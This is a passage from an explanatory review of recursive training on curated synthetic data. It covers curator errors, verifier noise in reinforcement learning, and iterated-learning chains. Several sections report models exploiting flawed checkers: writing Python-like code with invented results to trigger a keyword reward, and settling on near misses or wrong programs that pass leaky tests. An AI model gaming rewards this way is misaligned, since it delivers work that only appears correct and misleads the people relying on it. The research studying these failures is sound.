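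The third outcome is the least certain, because the published equations derive each new model from the owner's selection alone and don't specify how strongly the public's picks affect the next round. If the public's picks had their full effect, then with large K each cycle would multiply the probability of x by e^(r_O(x) + r_P(x)), where r_O and r_P are the owner's and the public's rewards. The loop would end at the outputs with the highest total reward, regardless of who chose first. Shared favourites have the highest total, so the first two outcomes would not change, but the owner would lose its advantage in the third.

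An experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, doesn't settle the matter because the paper gives two different ranges for the owner's preference. The owner wanted short responses, the public wanted responses of five or six words, and the average length settled at around four. The text gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words, so four would be a compromise outside it. A figure caption gives the range as three to four, so four would be the length within it closest to what the public wanted.

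Falahati and colleagues also state an impossibility result. They argue that when the two sides have different favourites, no loop of this kind can at once preserve what only one side loves, treat the two sides symmetrically, and reach the same outcome from every starting model.

### When curators take turns at random

The same group reached a more hopeful conclusion by changing how the curators share the work. In Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, chance decides who makes each selection. The curator with reward r₁ chooses with probability q, and the one with reward r₂ chooses otherwise. With a large K, one round is

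pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) [ q e^(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) e^(r₂(x))/Z₂ ],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current model's averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂). Dividing by these averages protects variety. When the first curator's favourites become scarce, Z₁ falls, and each selection by that curator gives the remaining favourites a bigger boost. In plain terms, a curator who rarely sees what they like picks it whenever it turns up.

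The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the first model can produce two separate groups of near-favourites, one for each curator. Each curator must also value the other's favourites much less than their own. Let κ be roughly the value of e^r that a curator gives the other's favourites, divided by the value they give their own. If κ is the same for both curators and q lies between κ and 1 − κ, the first curator's favourites end up with a share between (q − κ)/(1 − κ) and q/(1 − κ). As κ goes to zero, the share goes to q.

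If the model has only two possible outputs, the first curator's favourite settles at a share of (q − (1 − q)κ)/(1 − κ), or at zero if that is negative. If that curator makes 30 per cent of the choices (q = 0.3), their favourite settles at 26 per cent of the output when the leakage κ is 0.1 and disappears when κ is 0.5.

Another condition is that everything outside the two groups loses share in every round, so no compromise can appeal too strongly to both curators. Suppose two equally influential curators each assign e^r = 9 to their own favourite and 1 to the other's. An output that both rate above the average of 5 would displace both favourites. Falahati and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in a simulation with two favourite points on a plane. When the points were less than about 2 units apart, the model moved to a region between them and its outputs lost variety.

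They interpret the surviving mixture as a bargain. In game theory, the Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. The weighted version raises the two gains to the powers q and 1 − q before multiplying them. Here the possible deals are mixtures with a share s of the first curator's favourites, and each curator's fallback is a model that produces only the other's favourites. The gains are then proportional to s and 1 − s, and the product s^q (1 − s)^(1−q) is largest at s = q. This is the loop's end point when leakage vanishes and each curator likes all outputs within a group equally. This is bargaining only in a limited sense, because compromise outputs are not among the possible deals and the weights are just how often each curator chooses.

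Falahati and colleagues gave each curator a different favourite class on CIFAR-10 and measured the variety of the images by entropy, which is 0 when all images belong to one class and 2.3 when ten classes are equally common. Entropy was 0.03 with one curator, 1.10 with two equal ones and 1.69 with five. For unequal influence with q = 0.3, the limiting theory predicts a 30–70 split between two classes, which would give an entropy of 0.61. The measured value was 0.04, which means almost all images belonged to one class.

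The number of samples per choice, K, may explain the gap. The theorem assumes a very large K, but a rare output can become at most K times as common in one round, and only in the selections made by the curator who prefers it. If that curator makes a share q of the selections, the other curator never picks the output, and qK is below 1, the output dies out. With two samples per choice, a curator who makes fewer than half of the selections would eventually lose all the outputs they prefer.

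The random-turn loop also suggests that the impossibility result is too broad as stated. With two outputs, two curators with opposite tastes and q = 0.5, every first model that can produce both outputs ends up producing each 50 per cent of the time, and swapping the curators changes nothing. The impossibility may hold for curators who filter one after the other, but not for every loop built on the e^r rule.

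All these results concern a single model. When several models learn from one another's output and their users want different things, stronger curation does not necessarily bring a model closer to its users' preferences, according to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026).

### When the favourite is also true

The loop can still converge to the truth if the outputs with the highest reward are the true ones. For example, a curator who checks answers to arithmetic problems likes correct answers best. If a problem has one correct answer and the first model sometimes gives it, the loop converges to that answer. The curator can rank the wrong answers in any order, because only the top of the ranking affects the limit.

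The same process can also amplify a mistake. Suppose a curator scores correct answers far above nearly all wrong ones, but scores one persuasive mistake 0.1 higher than the correct answer. If the first model makes that mistake once in a thousand attempts and is otherwise right, then with a large K the mistake becomes as common as the correct answer after about 70 rounds and makes up 96 per cent of the output after 100.

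The agreement is also harder to reach when the truth is a whole distribution, as with heights. No single height is the true one, so a curator who prefers some heights to others will distort the distribution. Only a curator who likes all realistic outputs equally, and everything else less, would leave the proportions alone. The loop would then preserve the proportions the first model had learned, including its mistakes.

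## The case that an imperfect filter can still lead to the truth

Few developers have a curator who is always right, but there is a good argument that they do not need one. Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, as in arithmetic, and that the curator accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Each round of retraining on the accepted answers then triples the odds of a right answer, so the curator's errors slow the model's progress towards the truth but do not prevent it. A model that starts out right 60 per cent of the time reaches 82 per cent after one round, 93 after two and 98 after three.

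### When right labels are in the majority

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved a version of this for a single round of selection. Their task is to sort inputs into two classes. A generator labels new inputs and gets a share p of them wrong. The curator keeps a correctly labelled example with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. The developer then fits a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, to whatever the curator kept. With unlimited data, the result depends on whether p is below the threshold

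p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Below the threshold, the new classifier agrees everywhere with the best possible one. Above it, the classifier gets everything the wrong way round.

After filtering, a share (1 − p)φ of the original examples remain with right labels and a share pψ with wrong ones, so right labels are in the majority exactly when p is below p*. This threshold is one half without a curator and 1 with a perfect curator. For a curator who keeps 90 per cent of right labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones, it is 0.75, so the generator can be wrong about almost three quarters of the inputs. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a curator who kept 9 per cent and 3 per cent would have the same one, but the developer would have to generate ten times as much data to end up with the same amount.

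Feng and colleagues also tested selection on tasks that fit the theory less closely, including one in which a small neural network predicted the eigenvalues of matrices. About 20 per cent of its predictions were correct to within 1 per cent. The researchers then trained new networks on the predictions of this first network, the generator. Without a curator, even 10 million synthetic examples produced a network worse than the generator, whereas a perfect curator nearly doubled the accuracy. Noisy curators kept every correct prediction and a random share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new network began to beat the generator when p* passed about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping about 54 per cent of the wrong predictions.

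In the other task, the language model Llama-2 summarised news articles. Training on the summaries that Llama-2 itself found most predictable produced a better model than the generator. Selecting with Llama-3 did about as well as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries. Feng and colleagues had measured a version of p* for each curator, which was consistent with these results. They recommend estimating it before training, because a model that writes well may still select poorly from another model's output.

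One of their simulations is less encouraging. With a fairly weak curator, a classifier trained on about 10,000 accepted examples did better than one trained on more. A consistent bias in the curator could explain this, since more data does not remove it.

### Poor answers and a reliable check

Selection can't supply an answer that the model never gives. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, therefore add an outside source of answers, and they prove that this source can be very poor. Each round of their procedure has four steps:

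1. The model answers every question k times.
2. A quality check keeps a right answer to each question, if there is one.
3. The remaining questions go to an outside labeller, who gets at least a share β of them right but doesn't indicate which.
4. The developer adds the kept answers and all the labeller's answers to the existing training data, giving the labeller's answers a fixed total weight α, and retrains.

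Suppose there are N questions, and the developer wants the model to be right at least 1 − ε of the time. The theorem guarantees this, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, after T rounds if

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1 and k ≥ (2 ln T + ln N)/β.

For example, a developer might have 7,000 questions, a labeller who is right one time in ten, and a target of 95 per cent. With α set to 0.05, the developer needs 58 rounds and 170 attempts at each question per round.

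The labeller's wrong answers do little harm because the procedure never reinforces them. Once the labeller gets a question right, the model gives that answer at least occasionally. With enough attempts, the right answer turns up again, the quality check keeps it, and its weight in the training data grows every round. The number of unsolved questions shrinks by a factor of about 1 − β per round, so the labeller's fixed weight is divided among fewer questions each round, and a new right answer can outweigh the old wrong ones.

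Amin and colleagues retrained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for five rounds on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on new problems began at 22 per cent, then fell to 15 per cent without curation or rose to 37 per cent with filtering alone. Adding the labeller raised it to 45 per cent, or 44 per cent when half of the labeller's answers were wrong. The labeller made no clear difference to performance on new programming problems.

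This is strong evidence that a developer can use bad data, but much weaker evidence about what happens with a bad curator, because the theorem assumes a quality check that never errs. Amin and colleagues leave imperfect filters to future work.

### Youden's index and the direction of learning

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) present a theory that does allow the checker to make mistakes. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training language models on mathematics and code. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and a training step makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Each step is in effect a small round of the retraining loop, with the checker as the curator.

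Two numbers describe the curator. The *true positive rate*, TPR, is the probability of accepting a right answer, and the *false positive rate*, FPR, is the probability of accepting a wrong one. Their difference is *Youden's index*, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests:

J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect curator has J = 1, and one who accepts answers at random has J = 0. If J is negative, the curator is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

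The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation σ. Right answers earn TPR on average and wrong answers earn FPR, so after this rescaling the average right answer scores J/σ more than the average wrong one. If p is now the share of wrong answers to a given problem and the training steps are small, then

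dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ² = a(1 − a), where a = TPR − Jp is the share of attempts that the curator accepts. (When there are several right or wrong answers, an extra positive factor appears, which depends on how evenly the model spreads its attempts among them.)

When the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, every factor on the right apart from J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. If J is positive, the share falls to zero. If J is negative, it rises to 1, and the model loses whatever accuracy it had. At J = 0 there is no systematic change. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that halving J roughly doubles the training time, but the model still ends up with only right answers.

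The delay can be much longer near the end of training. Eventually, p falls in proportion to 1/t² if the curator never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if the curator rejects even a few, because false rejections still cause variation in the rewards when hardly any wrong answers are left. With η = 1, training with a perfect curator takes about 200 units of time to reduce the wrong answers to one in 10,000. With a curator who has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, it takes about 4,300.

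To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and randomly changed some of them before using them as rewards. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of 594 other problems on the first attempt. The table gives its success rate after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

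| J | False positive rate | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The change of direction around J = 0 is clear. The claim about the end point is harder to judge, because the runs stopped while the noisy models were still behind, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the limit. In the two rows with J = 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The equation explains this difference better than the late-stage rates to which Rad and colleagues link it. When 87 per cent of answers are wrong, as at the start here, σ is less than half as large for the curator who never accepts a wrong answer, so learning is more than twice as fast. Going by the late-stage rates, the curator who never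 rejects a right answer should have done better, but that curator did worse.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a more striking case of tolerance to random errors. A larger Qwen model scored 72 per cent on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions were reversed, compared with 76 per cent with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed, which corresponds to J = 0.4, so a positive J does not always prevent collapse, even when the errors are random.

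### The effect of a reference model

Many developers penalize the model, as in RLHF, for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model. The coding experiments had no such penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the share of wrong answers settles where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance. When J is positive, that share lies between zero and the reference model's share of wrong answers.

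The penalty limits the damage from a curator with a negative J, because the model can no longer become entirely wrong. But it also means that noise affects where training ends up, as well as how fast it gets there. Suppose the reference model is wrong 40 per cent of the time, each problem has one right and one wrong answer, and the penalty's strength is a tenth of the learning rate. By the equation of Rad and colleagues, a model trained with a perfect curator ends up wrong about 3 per cent of the time. If the curator has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.38, the model ends up wrong about 8 per cent of the time, however long training continues.

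### A test suite with real gaps

A wrong program that passes a real test suite once will pass it every time, whereas with random verdicts it might fail the next time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined how this consistency affects training and preregistered the main comparisons.

Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 short Python problems in two ways. In the "leaky" version, the reward came from the problems' original tests, about three per problem. In the "hardened" version, it came from a newer set of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and each version ran five times for 400 steps.

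The leaky tests inflated the model's average training reward by 8.4 percentage points relative to the hardened tests. But on problems not used in training, the model trained with the hardened tests was ahead by only 0.2 points, and the upper confidence limit of 0.75 was well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5. The model also did not learn to exploit the gaps in the leaky tests. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, with no clear trend. Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth in this share, although for one of them a modest rise could easily have gone undetected.

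Some of the leaked reward still went to programs with real bugs. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the newer tests and classed 48 per cent as genuinely wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61 per cent. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits.

The leaks were also predictable. Zhang had drawn 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and noted which problems had wrong programs that passed. On those 77 problems, 46 per cent of rewarded answers later failed the newer tests, compared with 2 per cent on the rest. The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes more than it taught new ones.

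Zhang points out that a suite like this has a positive J overall, and Rad and colleagues predict that wrong answers don't increase when J is positive. They also predict that wrong answers die out, but the share of false passes fell only slightly in one of Zhang's three models and stayed level in the other two.

### One mistake that the curator believes in

An average such as J can hide large differences between mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and makes various common mistakes 35 per cent of the time. In the remaining 5 per cent, it gives one particular wrong answer that the curator believes. The curator accepts the correct answer 90 per cent of the time, the common mistakes 30 per cent and the wrong answer it believes 95 per cent.

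If each new model reproduces the mix of accepted answers, the share of answer i after t rounds is proportional to pᵢqᵢᵗ, where pᵢ is its starting share and qᵢ is its pass rate. The shares change as in the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, with the pass rate in place of e^r.

| Round | Correct | Common mistakes | Favoured mistake | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 78% | 15% | 7% | 0.40 |
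| 2 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.01 |
| 20 | 80% | 0% | 20% | −0.05 |
| 46 | 50% | 0% | 50% | −0.05 |
| 100 | 5% | 0% | 95% | −0.05 |

At the start, this curator looks good by every average measure. J is 0.52, because wrong answers pass only 38 per cent of the time on average. Feng and colleagues' threshold would be 70 per cent wrong answers, far above the actual 40 per cent. Accuracy climbs to 90 per cent in the first few rounds but then falls, and at about round 46 the favoured mistake becomes more common than the correct answer.

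Accuracy rises in a given round exactly when J is positive. But J depends on the current mix of mistakes, and the filter changes that mix by removing the mistakes the curator recognises and leaving the one the curator believes is correct. By round 4, the average pass rate of wrong answers has risen to 91 per cent, just above that of the correct answer, although the curator's standards have not changed.

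A developer who measured J only at the start could not have predicted this outcome. If the favoured mistake passed 85 per cent of the time instead of 95, J would start at 0.53 instead of 0.52, but the loop would end at the truth. A much less discerning curator, who accepted the correct answer 90 per cent of the time and each mistake 80 per cent of the time, would have a J of only 0.10. The model would improve slowly under that curator, but its accuracy would be 99.7 per cent by round 46. The long-run result depends on whether any mistake the model can make has a higher pass rate than the correct answer, which an average error rate doesn't show.

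The same point applies to the running example with w = 2, where the curator accepts 84 per cent of samples from a model with the correct mean, 95 per cent from a model with a mean of 0, and 16 per cent from one with a mean of 3. J is therefore 0.68 when the mistaken mean is 3 but −0.11 when it is 0, which is where the estimate ends up.

Accuracy stops short of 100 per cent if the filter accepts a mistake as often as the correct answer, which may explain Zhang's level trend. If a test suite accepts every correct program but also always accepts one wrong program, the filter never changes the ratio between them. With the starting shares above, and the common mistakes still passing 30 per cent of the time, accuracy would rise to 92 per cent and stay there, and the other 8 per cent of answers would all be the mistake that the tests can't detect.

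The optimistic argument holds up well for a short loop, though, because a developer who stopped after four rounds would have a much better model.

### What the theorems assume about mistakes

None of the three theorems covers a curator like the one in the table.

With only two classes, as in Feng and colleagues' work, each input has just one wrong label, so different mistakes can't compete. The curator may still be worse on some inputs than on others, and a more flexible model could learn this difference. Suppose that on one topic the generator is wrong 60 per cent of the time, and the curator accepts 95 per cent of wrong labels and 90 per cent of right ones. Wrong labels then make up 61 per cent of the accepted examples on that topic. A model that could learn each topic separately would learn the wrong answer there, even if right labels were the majority overall.

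Amin and colleagues assume a perfect quality check, which rules out the favoured mistake. If the check accepted that mistake, a question the model had answered wrongly could count as solved. The question would then not go to the labeller, and the wrong answer would gain weight with each round.

Rad and colleagues allow the curator to make errors but assume "block symmetry", meaning that all wrong answers to a problem have the same pass rate. Training then spreads the remaining wrong answers more evenly instead of favoring one of them. They acknowledge that the pass rates for right and wrong answers may drift during training, and then their equation gives only the direction of training at that moment. Their coding experiments don't test the assumption, because the random changes to rewards gave every wrong program the same chance of a reward.

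Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how a checker's errors affect training in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer is easy to compute, and built specific errors into the checker. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Consistently accepting certain kinds of wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the models soon learned to get close and then stopped improving.

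In another version, the checker accepted every response containing the word "python". The models began to write Python-like code followed by invented results, and accuracy fell from 86 per cent to under 1 per cent, according to Gupta and Joshi. Responses like these always earned a reward, while a real calculation earned one only if it was right. This did not happen when the trigger word worked only half the time.

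The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. In some runs, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on both sides of the right answer, and the models merely stopped improving. When the checker accepted near misses on one side only, it made fewer errors, but all in the same direction, and performance could collapse.

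## The case that the model's own assumptions decide

Where the loop ends depends on the developer's assumptions as well as the curator's errors. In the running example, the same curator and acceptance rule can bring the estimate to 0, 0.31 or 0.72, depending on which parts of the model the developer relearns each round and which the developer assumes.

### One curator, three end points

Suppose again that the curator accepts values between −2 and 2, and that the first model is exactly right, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the developer re-estimates only the mean and keeps the standard deviation at 1, the estimate goes to 0, as the theorem of Yi and colleagues predicts. A second developer also re-estimates the standard deviation from the accepted samples but still assumes a normal distribution. A third assumes nothing about the shape and trains a model that reproduces the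 accepted samples exactly. The table shows the mean in each case, calculated round by round from the formulas for a truncated normal distribution. These calculations ignore sampling error and don't come from a published experiment.

| Round | Mean, noise fixed at 1 | Mean, spread re-estimated | Re-estimated standard deviation | Mean, accepted data copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
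| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Limit | 0 | about 0.31 | 0 | 0.72 |

All three developers train on the same accepted samples in the first round and get the same mean. Their results diverge in the second. With the noise reset to 1, the curator rejects 10 per cent of the new samples. With a re-estimated standard deviation of 0.78, the curator rejects only 5 per cent, because the first round has already removed most of the upper tail and the new model restores only part of it. With re-estimation, the curator rejects fewer than one sample in 250 by the tenth round, and the mean hardly moves. Even after a million rounds, the mean would be about 0.36.

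The mean stops short of 0 because the variance reaches 0 first. Once rejections are rare, nearly all the rejected samples lie just above 2, and removing them lowers the variance by about 2 − m times as much as it lowers the mean, m. After ten rounds the mean is 0.50 and the variance is 0.30. At this rate, lowering the mean to 0 would take 0.87 off the variance, so the variance reaches 0 when the mean is still about 0.31.

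Copying stops the movement after one round, as it did with the drawings of human figures, because applying the same yes-or-no filter twice has the same effect as applying it once. A relative threshold, by contrast, keeps rejecting samples in every round. With finite batches, the copied data would still lose variety by chance, as in the loop with no filter, until only one value remained, which would be 0.72 on average.

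These two loops are not contractions. If the first model had a mean of −1, the mean would approach −0.31 with a re-estimated spread and stay at −0.72 with copying. The original data therefore still affect the result, although neither loop preserves the truth.

The result for copying also depends on the curator being perfectly consistent. Suppose it always accepts values within 1 of its centre but accepts those between 1 and 2 away only half the time. Each round halves the number of outer values relative to inner ones, until only values within 1 of the centre remain and the mean is 0.28. The favoured mistake took over for the same reason. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) also concludes that only the outputs with the highest acceptance rate survive a fixed filter, although its condition for a stable model is only that all the outputs the model still produces have the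 same acceptance rate.

### A chain of Bayesian learners

Resetting the noise to 1 is a strong assumption, because no amount of data can change it. Most learners have weaker assumptions, which make some conclusions easier to reach than others. Well before synthetic data became a concern, cognitive scientists studied what happens to such assumptions over many rounds of *iterated learning*, in which one person learns a language or a skill from another and then teaches it to the next.

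The central result comes from Griffiths and Kalish, in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*. Each Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for every hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule. If all the learners share the same prior, the chain converges to that prior, meaning that after enough generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals its prior probability.

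The proof is short. Let h be a hypothesis, such as a grammar, and d the data that one learner produces for the next. Each learner receives d and draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior, p(h|d), which is proportional to p(d|h)p(h). The learner then generates new data from p(d|h). Suppose that the current learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The probability that the next learner holds hypothesis h′ is

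Σ_d p(h′|d) Σ_h p(d|h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′|d) p(d) = p(h′).

The inner sum is the overall probability of the data, p(d), and averaging the posterior over all possible data gives back the prior. One generation therefore leaves the prior unchanged, so the prior is a fixed point, though a distribution rather than a single value. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, its distribution approaches the prior wherever it starts. Statisticians call this procedure a *Gibbs sampler*, which draws from the joint distribution of two quantities by redrawing each in turn, given the other.

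In a version of the running example without a curator, the influence of the real data can disappear completely. Before seeing any data, each learner assumes that the mean is near 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It then sees 16 samples and, by Bayes' rule, gives the sample average 80 per cent of the weight in its best estimate and the prior's centre 20 per cent. The first learner sees real data with a mean of 1, and its estimate is 1.2 on average. By the tenth learner the average estimate is 1.89, and it continues towards 2. With 400 samples per generation, the prior gets only about 1 per cent of the weight and the distance to 2 takes about 70 generations to halve, but it still goes to zero.

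Each learner in this chain behaves reasonably, since a learner given an unbiased sample from the real source should combine it with prior knowledge. The chain goes wrong because each generation applies the same prior again to data that already reflect it.

### Choosing the most probable hypothesis

The theorem requires learners to *sample* from the posterior, so a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 30 per cent is chosen 30 per cent of the time. Many estimation methods instead pick the most probable hypothesis every time. *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) showed that the chain is then a variant of the expectation-maximization algorithm. That algorithm alternates between filling in missing data from the current estimate and choosing the best estimate for the completed data, and in a chain of learners all the data are filled in.

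The difference matters most when there are few hypotheses. Suppose there are two grammars, A and B, the prior gives A 60 per cent, and each learner hears one sentence. Learners who sample end up holding A 60 per cent of the time, however informative the sentence is. For learners who choose the more probable grammar, the outcome depends on how informative the sentence is. If it points to the teacher's grammar 55 per cent of the time, it is too weak to overturn the prior, so every learner chooses A. If it does so 70 per cent of the time, every learner chooses the grammar it points to, and in the long run A and B are equally common despite the prior.

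In the example with the prior centred on 2, both kinds of learner reach 2 on average. Learners who sample produce estimates with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the prior's. The estimates of learners who choose the most probable value vary by only a third.

The theorem also assumes that each learner has one teacher. When each learner settles on a single language after hearing several people, the outcome can depend on the languages the population started with as well as on the prior.

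### Adding a curator to the chain

The proof by Griffiths and Kalish includes neither the truth nor a curator. A curator is easy to add, and the result then depends on whether the learners know that the curator filters their data. If they know the acceptance rule and allow for it, p(d|h) becomes the probability of the *accepted* data under hypothesis h. The proof then holds unchanged, and the chain still converges to the prior. A biased curator can only slow down or speed up that convergence.

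Learners who treat the accepted samples as if they were unselected settle between the curator's centre and the centre of their own prior. In the running example, suppose each learner has the prior centred on 2, the noise is still 1, and each learner receives 16 samples accepted by the curator with w = 2. If the learners choose the most probable mean, their estimates settle at about 0.95, ignoring sampling error. This is close to the truth only because the curator's error in one direction nearly cancels the learners' error in the other. With 400 accepted samples per round, the estimates settle at about 0.08. Batch size affects only the speed of convergence when the curator or the prior acts alone, but it also affects the end point when they act together, because more data per round gives the prior less weight against the curator's selection.

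The case for the model's assumptions is therefore strongest when each round adds little data or the model can learn only a narrow range of patterns. It is weakest when a flexible model trains on a huge batch. However, a flexible model can also come close to copying its training data, and then a curator who applies an absolute threshold soon has little left to reject.

### Experiments with people

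Psychologists had run chains of this kind long before the theorem. In Frederic Bartlett's experiments on "serial reproduction", published in 1932, each participant reconstructed something from memory, and the next worked from that reconstruction. According to *Iterated learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007), Bartlett concluded that the reproductions became more consistent with the participants' biases along the chain. The 2007 paper set out to test this process in a controlled setting.

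Their participants learned the relationship between two continuous quantities from examples and then took a test. Each participant's answers became the next participant's training examples. Dallinger's *Transmitting functions*, a ready-made version of the experiment for researchers to run, summarises the finding as a return to the learners' prior beliefs. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that the chains converged to a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship the first person in the chain had learned.

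This can happen without any participant ignoring the examples, because a small error towards the familiar pattern is enough if the next person repeats it. The chains had no curator, so they correspond to the theorem in its original form.

### Experiments with language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the theorem to estimate a model's prior. If a chain converges to the learner's prior, the prior can be read from where the chain ends. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each with GPT-4, without changing its weights. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death. They then drew the next man's age at random between 1 and that prediction, and asked again.

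In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads, and its estimate determined the next ten flips. The chains started with coins that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time. Over the rounds, the estimates moved towards 0 and 100 per cent, as they had in similar experiments with people. Zhu and Griffiths list this task as converging after one round, which is hard to reconcile with the gradual shift they describe. They tested convergence in their causal tasks by comparing ranks. If they used the same test here, it could easily have missed estimates spreading out evenly in both directions.

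The researchers also checked whether the end point of a chain predicts anything outside the chain. GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein affects a gene, and the chains settled after seven or eight rounds. The researchers then used the resulting prior to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions of the same kind. For proteins that prevent an effect, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.79, compared with 0.72 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely, although the chain-derived prior had a slightly larger average error. For proteins that cause an effect, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.85. The chains seem to have recovered something real about GPT-4, but not much more than a neutral assumption would have given.

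Guo and colleagues ran the experiment with training instead of prompts. They retrained two language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, for ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the next model on them. They started each time from the same base model rather than the previous generation's, so every learner began with the same assumptions, as in the theorem. If training continues from the latest model instead, the assumptions change from round to round, and the theorem doesn't apply directly.

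Without a filter, the language became more regular and less varied. In English, the share of regular verb forms rose from 62 to 87 per cent. Rare irregular forms gave way to regular ones by the third generation, as when "wrung" became "wringed", while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. German and Turkish also became more regular. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 per cent of its original variety, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. The losses closely matched a curve that earlier researchers had fitted to human language use.

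In their main test, Guo and colleagues used a correlation to measure *compositionality*, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. In LLaMA-2's output, compositionality rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In a second set of chains, which started from artificial text with no irregular forms, it rose slightly from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. Guo and colleagues regard the similar final values as consistent with convergence to a shared prior.

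This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. In the chain that started from natural text, the score was still falling between the seventh and tenth generations, so the experiment ended before the chain had settled. Two chains can also have the same score on one measure but produce different language. The score fell below the 0.43 that Guo and colleagues measured in human writing, the base model's main source of training text. If the base model's "prior" were simply the kind of text it had learned to write, the chain should have ended nearer to that level. The relevant assumptions must include biases in how the model learns from new text, which nobody measured separately. Guo and colleagues call the link to Bayesian learning a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

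Adding a curator changed the result. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored the passages on question answering, consistency and summarisation, and the researchers kept the best 70 per cent. Compositionality was still 0.48 in the tenth generation, and verb regularity rose only to 71 per cent. When they kept a random 70 per cent instead, compositionality was 0.33, about the same as with no filter. The base model's assumptions were identical in all these runs, so they cannot have determined the outcome alone. The curator and the learner both had an effect, as in the calculation with 16 and 400 samples.

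### Sampling and training choices

Some of what looks like a model's prior may come from the way developers sample and train. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, start from a simple argument. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected change at the first step is zero:

E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Like the unfiltered loop in the running example, this kind of training moves the model at random, with no preferred direction.

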